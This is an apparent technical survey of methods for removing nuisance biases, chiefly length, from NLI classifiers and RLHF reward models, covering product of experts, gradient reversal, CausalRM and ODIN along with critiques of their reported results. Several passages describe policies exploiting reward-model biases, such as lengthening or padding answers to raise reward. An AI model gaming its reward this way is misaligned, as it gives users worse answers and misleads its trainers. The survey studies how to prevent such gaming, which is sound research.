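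Xiong and colleagues prove that, in general, the corrected model departs from the best prediction on the training distribution exactly when the blinded model gives that prediction a higher probability than the full input justifies (here 95% against 90%). They found that existing blinded models for language inference and fact checking had inaccurate probabilities. One remedy they tested, temperature scaling, divides the blinded model's log-odds by a number fitted to the data, which should be about 3.5 in this example. Correcting the probabilities before using the blinded model improved accuracy on test data with a different bias.

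A blinded model can also be right on average but wrong for each type of pair. Suppose the longer response wins 90% of pairs about open-ended chat and 50% of pairs about mathematics, with equal numbers of each. A model that sees only length learns the average, 70%, and favors the longer response by 0.85 in log-odds in every pair. The main evaluator makes up the difference by learning to favor longer chat responses by 1.35 and shorter mathematics responses by 0.85, which gives it opposite length biases on the two types of pair.

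Clark and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They added one token that usually gave away the label and another that showed whether the first was reliable, but let the blinded model see only the first. When the first token was random, the main model assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label that token indicated, while an unbiased model would assign 33%. Their fix, which they call a learned mixin, multiplies the blinded model's log-probabilities by a number that the main model computes from the input. This number was almost zero when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. Accuracy on test data with random tokens was 63.2% with ordinary training, 71.9% with the product of experts and 75.8% with the learned mixin.

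This fix fails if the main model sets the number to zero everywhere and learns the bias itself. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on question answering tasks and added a penalty against it. On a visual question answering dataset with changed answer frequencies, accuracy was 39.9% with the product of experts, 48.7% with the learned mixin and 52.1% with the penalty added. They chose the strength of the penalty on the test data, so the last figure is probably too high.

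### Results in natural language inference and fact checking

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested both of their methods with the language model BERT. For sentence pairs, they used HANS, where shared words no longer signal implication, and gave the blinded model mainly features of word overlap. For fact checking, they used FEVER, a dataset of claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and gave the blinded model only the claim. In the FEVER test set, each claim appears with each label. Unlike Clark's group, they trained the blinded and main models together, but they gave the blinded model its own loss and kept that loss from changing any part the two models shared.

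Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, reran the published code with six random seeds.

| Training method | HANS, original (%) | HANS, rerun (%) | FEVER, original (%) | FEVER, rerun (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9 | 62.9 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Product of experts | 66.3 | 63.6 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Debiased focal loss | 69.3 | 66.1 | 64.0 | 65.1 |

The gain on FEVER persisted, but on HANS the gain from the product of experts shrank from 4.4 points to 0.8, well within the 2-to-3-point spread between seeds.

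Modarressi and colleagues also object that a correct prediction from the blinded model doesn't mean the example is biased, since the main model may reach the same answer in a better way. They measure how much each model relies on each word. Their method uses the product of experts when the two models rely on the same words, and otherwise moves toward ordinary training. This raised accuracy to 68.1% on HANS and 67.0% on FEVER.

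He and colleagues similarly caution that a model's score on shuffled text isn't entirely due to bias. A model that saw only the unordered words of both sentences reached 81.2% on SNLI, compared with 61.8% for one that saw only the hypothesis. Correcting for a blinded model this accurate also leaves the main model fewer examples to learn from. In *General Greedy De-bias Learning*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that when a blinded model confidently predicts a large part of the data, the main model may learn some labels poorly. They therefore trained the main model on all examples at first and shifted the emphasis to the hard ones later.

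In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model on SNLI and corrected it with a blinded model given only the hypothesis. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of examples on which the two models agreed fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. Despite the paper's title, the method is a form of reweighting that divides each example's loss by a power of the highest probability the blinded model assigns to any label, whether or not that label is correct.

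The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. Only the lower figure fits the other results, because two models that are right on 57.7% and 89.1% of the same examples must agree on at least 46.8% of them, which is more than the paper reports. With the lower figure, the models would agree on about 44% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so the correction removed most of the agreement above that level. It is less clear whether the correction made the main model more robust. On 150 SNLI examples with negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six examples. The graph comparing different correction strengths shows simulated data.

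### The first product of experts for a reward model

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a product of experts to reduce length bias in reward models. Their main expert was a language model with 7 billion parameters. The blinded expert had 560 million and received the same text with Gaussian noise added to the token embeddings. They gave the blinded expert a higher learning rate because they expected small models with large learning rates to pick up simple patterns. They recommended three times the main expert's rate, though their reported settings differ by a factor of only 1.6.

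Shen and colleagues train both experts together on the combined score, then discard the blinded one. Their formula multiplies the two rewards by adding their logarithms, which are undefined for negative rewards. In their experiments, they presumably added the scores themselves, as in the derivation above.

They trained on HH-RLHF and rm-static, a version of the same data. They then used reinforcement learning to train three policies against an ordinary reward model and against the corrected main expert. The table gives average output lengths on HH-RLHF prompts, apparently in characters, and the rank correlation between reward and length.

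| Starting model | Length before training | With ordinary reward model | With corrected main expert | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The correction roughly halved the growth in length, and for Alpaca removed nearly 60% of it. The correlations fell but did not disappear.

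In human ratings, with a tie counting as half a win, the Alpaca policy trained with the corrected expert won 57.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 54.2% against the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 59.6% and 56.4%. Shen and colleagues say they could collect only a limited number of human ratings. The smaller margin over the starting model suggests that training with the ordinary reward model may have made Alpaca slightly worse.

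### What the blinded expert could read

The paper's appendix reports how often each expert picks the chosen response, for BLOOMZ models of four sizes.

| Model size | Blinded expert (%) | Main expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| 3 billion | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| 7.1 billion | 66.7 | 67.5 |

Shen and colleagues seem to have enlarged the main expert and the blinded expert together. A 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model scored 66.9% with ordinary training but 57.1% when trained with a blinded expert, and a small blinded expert is unlikely to have caused such a large drop.

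At every size, the blinded expert's accuracy is within a point of the main expert's. If the blinded expert had learned only length, its accuracy should have stayed near that of a rule that always picks the longer response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) reports that the chosen response is longer in 58% of rm-static test pairs. The smallest blinded expert scores slightly below this figure, and the largest scores almost 9 points above it. The test sets may not be identical, and a better rule could use how much longer a response is, but length alone probably doesn't explain a gap of that size.

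The larger blinded experts may have used other nuisance features, such as a polite tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) studied length, refusals, toxicity and similarity to the prompt in HH-RLHF. Each feature had only a weak effect alone, but combinations of them influenced what reward models learned. Some of these features, such as refusals, are partly content.

Leaked content seems the more likely explanation for most of the rise, because larger models understand text better but have little room to improve at measuring its length. The noise did not prevent this leak. The labels in the paper's comparison of variants are ambiguous, but on any reading, adding noise changed the blinded expert's accuracy by only about 0.15 points, so it probably removed very little information.

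Joint training makes leakage easier. Clark's method fixes the blinded model before the main model starts to learn, so the difference between the full log-odds and the blinded score is well defined. When both experts learn from one combined loss, that loss depends only on the sum of their scores. In the worked example, the main expert could learn 1.00 for content and the blinded expert 0.39, or the reverse, and the loss would be the same. Only the noise, the smaller network and the learning rate influence how the experts divide the content.

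Shen and colleagues also trained an Alpaca policy with the blinded expert alone. Its outputs were almost as long as those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model (684 against 689), so the blinded expert had learned the preference for length. On rm-static prompts, however, four of five reward models scored this policy above both the ordinary policy and the one trained with the corrected expert. Two of those four were corrected reward models. Either the blinded expert had taught the policy something useful or the corrected models still rewarded the bias, and in both cases the separation was incomplete. The fifth model, built on a different language model, scored the policy below the untrained starting model.

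The main experiments used the smallest blinded expert, whose 56.4% accuracy is consistent with a rule based only on length, so the shorter outputs and better win rates may come from a fairly clean correction. The results for larger models suggest that a developer can't rely on mild noise to keep the correction clean.

### A correction that sees only a number

Zhao and colleagues avoid this leak by giving the blinded model only the length of the response. They first train an ordinary reward model, leaving its length bias intact. They then train a small network that turns the length into 32 numbers and uses them to predict the reward model's score. The training maximizes the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. The network can fit a curve, whereas earlier corrections assumed that each extra token adds the same amount to the reward.

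In the last stage, the reward model trains on

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+|\rho(r,\hat r)|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, $r$ the reward, $\hat r$ the reward predicted from length and $\rho$ their correlation. The two models take turns, each training for eight steps while the other stays fixed. If the reward model finds a new way to favour certain lengths, the small network can learn it and the penalty returns.

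In one fitted curve, the reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, declining slightly in places. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short responses or too strong for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested two reward models on rm-static and split the test pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected response was longer.

| Reward model | All pairs (%) | Chosen response longer (%) | Rejected response longer (%) |
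|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between the two groups narrowed from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma.

The corrected reward models also selected better outputs. When each chose the best of eight responses, the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 68.3% to 72.6% for Qwen and from 62.9% to 66.7% for Gemma. Policies were also trained directly on 8,000 preference pairs relabeled by the reward models. For Qwen, the adjusted win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, while average length fell from 254 tokens to 174. On both measures, the method beat two corrections that assume a linear relationship.

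The small network doesn't receive the answer's text, but length can still predict content. In the worked example, the longer response also has the better content in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of pairs, so an evaluator that scored only content would slightly favour longer responses on average. A product of experts with a length-only model would leave that evaluator unchanged. Zhao's penalty acts on the correlation, so it would push the evaluator to penalise length. Removing the correlation completely while keeping the 1.39 for content would require deducting about 0.33 from the longer response's score. The Bradley–Terry loss works against this, so the effect depends on the balance between the two terms. Zhao and colleagues question whether the correlation should be zero.

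## Gradient reversal: training a representation to hide information from an adversary

Gradient reversal removes information inside the network during training, whereas masking, shuffling and noise remove it before a model reads the input. A small second model, the adversary, learns to predict some feature from the network's internal representation, while the network learns to make that prediction fail. The developer needs a label for the feature, but doesn't have to know which words carry it.

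### How the sign flip works

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced the technique for image classifiers that had to work on a new kind of picture. They had labels for one kind of picture only, and wanted features that look the same in both kinds. Their network has three parts:

- The **encoder** turns the input into a vector.
- The **task head** predicts the label from that vector.
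- The **adversary** reads the same vector and predicts the feature to be hidden, in their case which kind of picture it was.

In a reward model, the encoder would be the language model, and the task head would be the layer that outputs the score. The adversary might predict whether a response is longer than the one it is compared with.

Write $f$, $g$ and $a$ for the three parts. Training looks for a saddle point of

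$$E(f,g,a)=L_{\text{task}}(f,g)-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}(f,a).$$

The encoder and task head minimise $E$, while the adversary maximises it by minimising its own loss. At a saddle point, neither side can improve by changing only its own parameters.

Standard training software minimises a single loss, so Ganin and Lempitsky put an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward, this layer copies the vector unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. The adversary still receives its normal gradient and gets better at its task, but the encoder receives the opposite one. With learning rate $\mu$, the encoder's parameters change by

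$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right).$$

Without the second minus sign, the encoder would make the feature easier to read.

The weight $\lambda$ determines how much task performance the encoder gives up to hide the feature. An untrained adversary gives a noisy signal, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 towards 1. It reached 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. On handwritten digits blended into colour photographs, their method raised accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled examples of the blended digits. The method failed to adapt a network from plain handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) applied a similar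 objective to sentiment analysis.

### What the optimum guarantees

Suppose the adversary always makes the best possible prediction of the hidden feature $z$ from the representation $h$. Its average loss is then $H(z\mid h)$, the uncertainty about $z$ that remains once $h$ is known. This equals $H(z)-I(h;z)$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the two. The data fix $H(z)$, so the encoder and task head are in effect minimising

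$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,I(h;z).$$

Mutual information is zero only when $h$ and $z$ are independent. If training reaches that point, no model can predict the feature from the representation.

Several things can keep the representation from becoming fully independent of the nuisance. With a moderate $\lambda$, the encoder keeps any information about the nuisance that reduces the task loss more than it increases the adversarial penalty. If the adversary is a single linear layer, the encoder only learns to hide the nuisance from linear predictors, and a more flexible model may still find it. Even a flexible adversary is rarely optimal, because the encoder changes while the adversary is learning. Full independence also removes some content whenever content and the nuisance are correlated.

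Training the encoder and the adversary at the same time can go wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose one entry of the representation is $a\ell$, where $\ell$ is +1 for the longer response and −1 for the shorter one, and the encoder controls $a$. The adversary multiplies this entry by a weight $v$ and gives the response a probability $\sigma(va\ell)$ of being the longer one. With $a=v=1$, it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73. One step of ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.1 would raise both $a$ and $v$ to 1.027. With the encoder's gradient reversed and $\lambda=1$, $v$ still rises to 1.027, but $a$ falls to 0.973.

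If this continues in small steps, $a$ reaches zero when $v$ is about 1.41. Length is then hidden, but $v$ is still positive, so the encoder can raise the adversary's loss further by making $a$ negative. The adversary's updates then lower $v$. When $v$ reaches zero, the adversary's predictions are no better than chance, but $a$ is now −1.41, so the representation stores length more strongly than at the start. $a$ and $v$ keep circling the solution without converging. In a real network, the task loss and other terms may dampen the circling, but an adversary at chance doesn't prove that the information is gone.

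### A new attacker finds what the adversary missed

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this gap in text classifiers trained on Twitter messages. The classifiers predicted either whether a message had contained positive or negative emojis or whether it had mentioned another user. The adversary tried to predict the message writer's race (inferred from location and wording), gender or age group. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time.

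After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data.

| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, ordinary training (%) | Attacker, adversarial training (%) | Task accuracy, ordinary (%) | Task accuracy, adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
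| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

For gender and age, the attacker did nearly as well as before, even though the training adversaries had all ended with accuracy within about four points of chance. That accuracy alone would have made the attributes look almost gone.

Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because attackers could also recover the attributes from the training messages, where the adversary had its best chance to remove them. On completely new messages, the attacker for race in the sentiment task did better still, at 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg found that messages whose authors' race was consistently recoverable contained rarer words, and suggest that these words had received too few updates to lose their association with race. The same could happen with a particular model's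 stock phrases in preference data.

Stronger adversaries helped only sometimes. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the network could no longer learn the task with ten adversaries or with $\lambda$ raised to 5. Elazar and Goldberg also made the attribute predict the label, for example by having one group write 80% of the positive messages and 20% of the negative ones. This is closer to preference data, where nuisance features predict which response wins. The attacker's accuracy on sentiment and race then fell from 73.5% to 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. Adversaries with larger hidden layers did worse than the standard one, leaving accuracy at 64–69%.

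### Hiding whatever the hypothesis gives away

Adversarial training can also target a nuisance that nobody has identified. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) used a main model that encodes the premise and hypothesis separately and then compares them. They trained an adversary to predict the label from the hypothesis representation alone. Reversing the adversary's gradient pushes the hypothesis encoder to drop anything that reveals the label without the premise.

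In a companion paper, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derived this objective by asking how well a model could predict the premise $P$ from the hypothesis $H$ and the label $y$. If premise and hypothesis are unrelated until the label is known, then

$$\log p(P\mid y,H)=\log p(y\mid P,H)-\log p(y\mid H)+\text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side subtracts a hypothesis-only prediction from the full one, much as a product of experts does. Here, though, the two predictions share an encoder, so training changes the hypothesis representation itself.

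The first test used artificial data. The premise implied the hypothesis if both began with the same letter, but in training, every implied hypothesis also ended with an extra "c". An ordinary model learned to look for the "c" and scored 50% when it was removed. Gradient reversal fixed this only when it was strong enough. With the reversed gradient scaled by 1, every run stayed at 50%, and with a scale of 3.5 or more, every run reached 100%.

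Results on real data were weaker. After training on SNLI, the method improved accuracy on nine of twelve other test sets, by less than two points on eight of them and by 6.5 points on the ninth. On SNLI's hard examples, the ones a hypothesis-only model gets wrong, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.3%. If the model had only stopped using giveaways, its accuracy on these examples shouldn't have fallen, so the encoder probably lost some content as well.

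The encoder also kept most of the cues that give away the label. When Belinkov and colleagues froze it and trained a new classifier on the hypothesis representations, the classifier did almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. Even with an untrained encoder with random weights, a new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. The word vectors at the input stayed fixed during training, so words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" remained recognisable whatever the encoder did with them.

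Belinkov's group also replaced some premises with random ones and reversed the gradient on those examples. At strong settings, this removed more of the bias than a random encoder does. But even the variant with the best validation accuracy scored only 78.3% on the SNLI test set, down from 84.2%, and 55.6% on the hard examples.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *BLIND* (2022) reports that adversarial training was too unstable to be practical for its task, and compares its own method with direct erasure instead. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports better results on chest X-rays. After ordinary training, a probe could recover demographic information with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. An ensemble of adversaries lowered this to between 0.52 and 0.77, depending on the settings, while the score for diagnosis fell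 only from 0.84 to between 0.81 and 0.83. These were exploratory runs with one random seed. Nonlinear probes also found information that linear probes had missed, so testing with a new attacker can still be misleading if the attacker is too simple.

### Hiding the nuisance or hiding the reward

One purpose of an adversary in a reward model is to keep a nuisance, such as length, from affecting the score. The adversary tries to predict length from the representation that produces the score. If no predictor can do this, the score can't depend on length.

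Other methods keep a separate representation for nuisance features and train it to contain no information about the reward. An adversary tries to predict from this representation which response won. If it fails, the representation contains nothing useful about the reward. But these methods apply no adversary to the representation that produces the score, so training does not penalize that one for encoding length. Both designs use the same reversal layer, and papers describe both as removing spurious information, so readers can easily assume that one design provides the other's guarantee.

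### Hiding the type of prompt from the score

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) treat the type of prompt as a nuisance and hide it from the representation used for scoring. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The data contain no helpfulness judgements for the second type of prompt, so a reward model trained on them may learn that the type of prompt matters when only the annotator's objective does.

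Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of the dataset with added synthetic labels, so that every pair had a label for each objective. They then built six training sets of 30,000 pairs. In the most extreme one, the objective always matched the type of prompt, and in the most balanced one it matched half the time. They compared three small networks on top of fixed vectors from an 8-billion-parameter language model:

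- The **base** network receives the objective as an extra input.
- The **two-headed** network computes one shared representation of 512 numbers and has a separate scoring head for each objective.
- The **adversarial** network adds an adversary to the two-headed one. It tries to predict the objective from the shared representation, and the reversal layer turns its gradient around.

The training data have no labels for the type of prompt, so the adversary predicts the objective instead. The more often the objective matches the type of prompt, the better it works as a stand-in.

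The table shows accuracy on inconsistent test pairs, where the objective doesn't match the prompt, such as a harmless cooking question judged for harmlessness.

| Training pairs where objective matches prompt (%) | Base (%) | Two heads (%) | Two heads and adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 70 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| 80 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
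| 90 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

The adversary helps most, by about 2.6 points, when 80% or 90% of the pairs match. On consistent test pairs, it raises accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so hiding the prompt type does no visible harm there. At 100% it doesn't help. Without inconsistent pairs, the training data contains no evidence about how each objective applies to the other type of prompt, and hiding the type doesn't add any.

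In the 50% row, the objective is unrelated to the text, so the adversary has nothing to detect. Accuracy still rises by 0.8 points, so part of the gain in the other rows may come from a general regularising effect of the extra loss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't report how well a new attacker could predict the prompt type from the representation, which would show how much information the adversarial training removed. The method also requires each annotator's objective, which they acknowledge developers usually don't know.

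### CausalRM: two representations and a reversed adversary

Yang and colleagues, in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, use gradient reversal to keep reward information out of a nuisance representation. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the vector $h$ that a 7-billion-parameter language model computes at the last token. Linear layers map $h$ to two random vectors, $z^c$ with 128 numbers for the causal factors and $z^{nc}$ with 512 numbers for the non-causal ones. For each vector, the layers output a mean and a variance. The model draws a sample during training and uses the mean when scoring new responses.

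The language model and all the added parts train together on

$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\beta_c\,\mathrm{KL}(z^c)+\beta_n\,\mathrm{KL}(z^{nc})+\gamma\,L_{\text{rec}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}},$$

except that the adversary minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$.

- **Preference loss.** $L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward is a linear function of $z^c$ alone.
- **Bottleneck.** Each KL term measures how far the distribution of a vector is from standard Gaussian noise. It acts as a charge for storing information.
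- **Reconstruction.** A linear decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from both vectors together, and $L_{\text{rec}}$ is its squared error. This stops the vectors from discarding too much.
- **Reversed adversary.** A single linear layer reads $z^{nc}$ and tries to predict the preferred response. The reversal layer then pushes the encoder to remove whatever helped it.

The adversarial term has a weight of 0.05, and the other three added terms have weights of 0.001 each. Training took 6.5 hours, compared with 6.2 for an ordinary reward model.

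CausalRM picked the correct mathematical solution in 70.1% of pairs from the training distribution and 85.6% of pairs from other datasets, compared with 67.9% and 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. To measure length bias, the researchers sorted correct solutions into bins by length and computed the standard deviation of the average reward across bins. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods designed to correct for length, and 0.14 for InfoRM, an earlier method with one vector and a bottleneck.

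The length measure compares rewards for answers to different problems, but Bradley–Terry training doesn't put those rewards on a common scale. A flatter curve may partly mean that the model's scores shift less from one problem to another. Padding the solutions, as Fein and colleagues did, would be a cleaner test.

To test for what they call sycophancy, Yang's group added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response was the chosen one 94% of the time. In the test pairs, they added the phrase to 30% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones, so it no longer predicted which response was chosen. This test measures reliance on an opening phrase and gives little evidence about whether the model rewards agreement with false claims.

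| Reward model | Accuracy with planted phrase, same distribution (%) | Change from clean training (points) | Accuracy with planted phrase, other datasets (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2 | −11.4 | 53.9 | −5.8 |
| InfoRM | 66.8 | −4.0 | 57.3 | −2.5 |
| CausalRM | 70.6 | −1.7 | 61.2 | −1.1 |

The ordinary model seems to have preferred the response with the phrase in almost every pair where only one response had it. If the researchers added the phrase to each test response independently, always having that preference would lower an otherwise unchanged model's accuracy from 70.6% to about 62%. CausalRM's accuracy fell very little.

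### Where the length goes

Yang's group says that $z^{nc}$ keeps features such as length and style away from the reward by absorbing them, but the training objective works against this absorption. Length predicts which response wins, so if $z^{nc}$ contains it, the adversary can use it and the reversed gradient pushes it out. Only features that don't predict the label can stay in $z^{nc}$, and those wouldn't have harmed the reward anyway.

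The other terms push length into $z^c$. The preference loss falls when $z^c$ contains anything that predicts the label, and the reconstruction loss falls when information missing from one vector is present in the other. Only the bottleneck on $z^c$ opposes this, and its effect is weak. In the earlier example, where the response with better content wins 80% of pairs and the longer one wins 70%, knowing the length lowers the preference loss by about 0.05. With a bottleneck weight of 0.001, storing a clear yes-or-no signal for each response adds only a few thousandths to the total loss. At the optimum, the reward should therefore give nearly full credit to both content (1.39) and length (0.85), as an ordinary reward model does.

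This agrees with Puli and colleagues' result that you can't tell from labelled pairs alone which predictive feature is the nuisance. Yang's group does prove that the causal factors can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation. But the proof assumes data from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently. It also assumes that $z^c$ has the same distribution in all of them, which no term in the training loss enforces.

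The same problem makes $z^{nc}$ useless as a blinded view, because the adversary removes the nuisance features that such a view has to keep.

### Which part produces the robustness

CausalRM still resists the planted phrase, which predicts the label far better than length usually does. The ablations, which remove one part at a time, help narrow down the cause.

| Version | Mathematics, same distribution (%) | Mathematics, other datasets (%) | Planted phrase, same distribution (%) | Planted phrase, other datasets (%) |
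|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |
| No reconstruction | 68.5 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| No bottleneck on $z^c$ | 67.3 | 81.1 | 70.1 | 57.1 |
| No adversary | 67.0 | 81.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| No bottleneck on $z^{nc}$ | 64.0 | 81.6 | 63.9 | 59.0 |
| No bottleneck on either | 60.4 | 74.6 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| One vector only | 66.1 | 82.5 | 66.8 | 57.3 |

A bottleneck without an adversary gives much of the improvement. On pairs from the training distribution, CausalRM beats the ordinary model by 11.4 points, and InfoRM, which has a bottleneck but no adversary, beats it by 7.6. Splitting the representation in two seems to add little by itself, since CausalRM without its adversary does about as well as InfoRM.

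The last row is hard to interpret because it matches the results for InfoRM in every column. The researchers say they ran InfoRM with a bottleneck weight of 0.1, a hundred times the weight in CausalRM. If the row comes from those runs, it differs from CausalRM in both bottleneck strength and number of vectors, so we can't tell from it what the second vector contributes.

Removing the adversary lowers every column by 3 to 4 points and raises the spread of rewards across lengths from 0.03 to 0.13. The reward head doesn't take $z^{nc}$ as input, so the adversary's effect on $z^{nc}$ can change the reward only through the parts that the two vectors share, mainly the language model underneath, which also receives the reversed gradient.

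One possible explanation is that the adversary penalises whatever is easiest to detect. A single linear layer will quickly find a fixed opening phrase. The reversed gradient then makes the language model encode that phrase less clearly in $h$, and $z^c$ also loses it because it comes from the same $h$. If so, the method would resist shortcuts because they are easy to detect, without separating causal from non-causal features. That would work well for a planted phrase but could fail for refusals, which are also easy to detect but are often part of the content.

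Removing the bottleneck on $z^{nc}$ does damage, perhaps because the reversed gradient then disturbs the shared language model enough to harm the reward. A classifier's loss has no upper limit when it is confidently wrong, so the encoder can keep raising the adversary's loss by making the numbers in $z^{nc}$ larger. The bottleneck limits this. With neither bottleneck, accuracy on the planted phrase falls below chance.

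The ablations don't show which explanation is right. Blocking the reversed gradient before it reaches the language model would be a direct test. If the robustness remained, the shared representation couldn't be the reason for it. Training new predictors of length and the planted phrase on $z^c$ would show whether the scoring representation still contained information about them, but Yang's group reports neither experiment.

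Experiments show that CausalRM's reward depends on at least one piece of content, the final answer to a mathematical problem. Replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one, and leaving the rest of the solution unchanged, lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model and 29.1% for InfoRM. Putting a correct answer into a wrong solution raised CausalRM's reward in 86.6% of cases. The adversary evidently didn't remove this information from the score. The final answer is easy to find because it sits in a marked box at a predictable place, though a model still has to work out whether it is right.

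## Removing a known nuisance without an adversary

Developers can measure many nuisance features directly, for example by counting the tokens, bullet points or exclamation marks in a response. They can then express the feature's removal as a mathematical condition, and train the evaluator or edit its internal vectors until the condition holds. The main conditions are zero correlation, low mutual information and equal averages, and each still allows some kinds of dependence on the nuisance.

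### ODIN: two heads and a correlation penalty

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave a reward model two output layers, called heads, that read the same internal vector. The quality head outputs a score $r^Q$ and the length head a score $r^L$. In training, the sum of the two has to predict which response won:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\log\sigma\big(r^Q(y^+)+r^L(y^+)-r^Q(y^-)-r^L(y^-)\big).$$

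This is a product of experts in which both experts share one network. A second loss determines which head learns the length. If $\ell$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation across a batch of responses, this loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}=|\rho(r^Q,\ell)|-\rho(r^L,\ell).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score rises linearly with length. A third loss pushes the weight vectors of the two heads toward a right angle. A quality head with all its weights at zero would trivially satisfy both extra losses, so the researchers fix the size of the weights. After training, they discard the length head and use $r^Q$ as the reward.

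The reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 22,000 pairs ranked by people. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and the Pearson correlation ended at −0.03. Accuracy fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the quality head beat those trained on an ordinary reward model at equal output lengths. Eight student raters also preferred them.

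The results are less encouraging when the test pairs are split by length. When the chosen response was longer, the ordinary reward model was right 86.8% of the time and ODIN 82.4%. When the rejected response was longer, the ordinary model was right 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%. ODIN still did worse than chance on these pairs, even though its reward had almost no correlation with length.

The longer answers may often have been better, which would explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that ODIN computes the correlation between length and reward across responses to different prompts, while a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has responses of 50 and 100 tokens, another has responses of 500 and 550, and the reward model scores the shorter response 3 and the longer one 4 for both prompts. The longer response scores higher in both pairs,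 but the correlation across all four responses is only 0.11.

### A U-shaped dependence

A reward model's scores can also have zero correlation with length and still depend on it nonlinearly. Suppose responses have 100, 200 or 300 tokens equally often, and the reward model scores them 2, 0 and 2. The scores are symmetric around the average length of 200 tokens, so the correlation is zero even though length completely determines the score. A policy that starts at 200 tokens can gain two points by padding its answers to 300.

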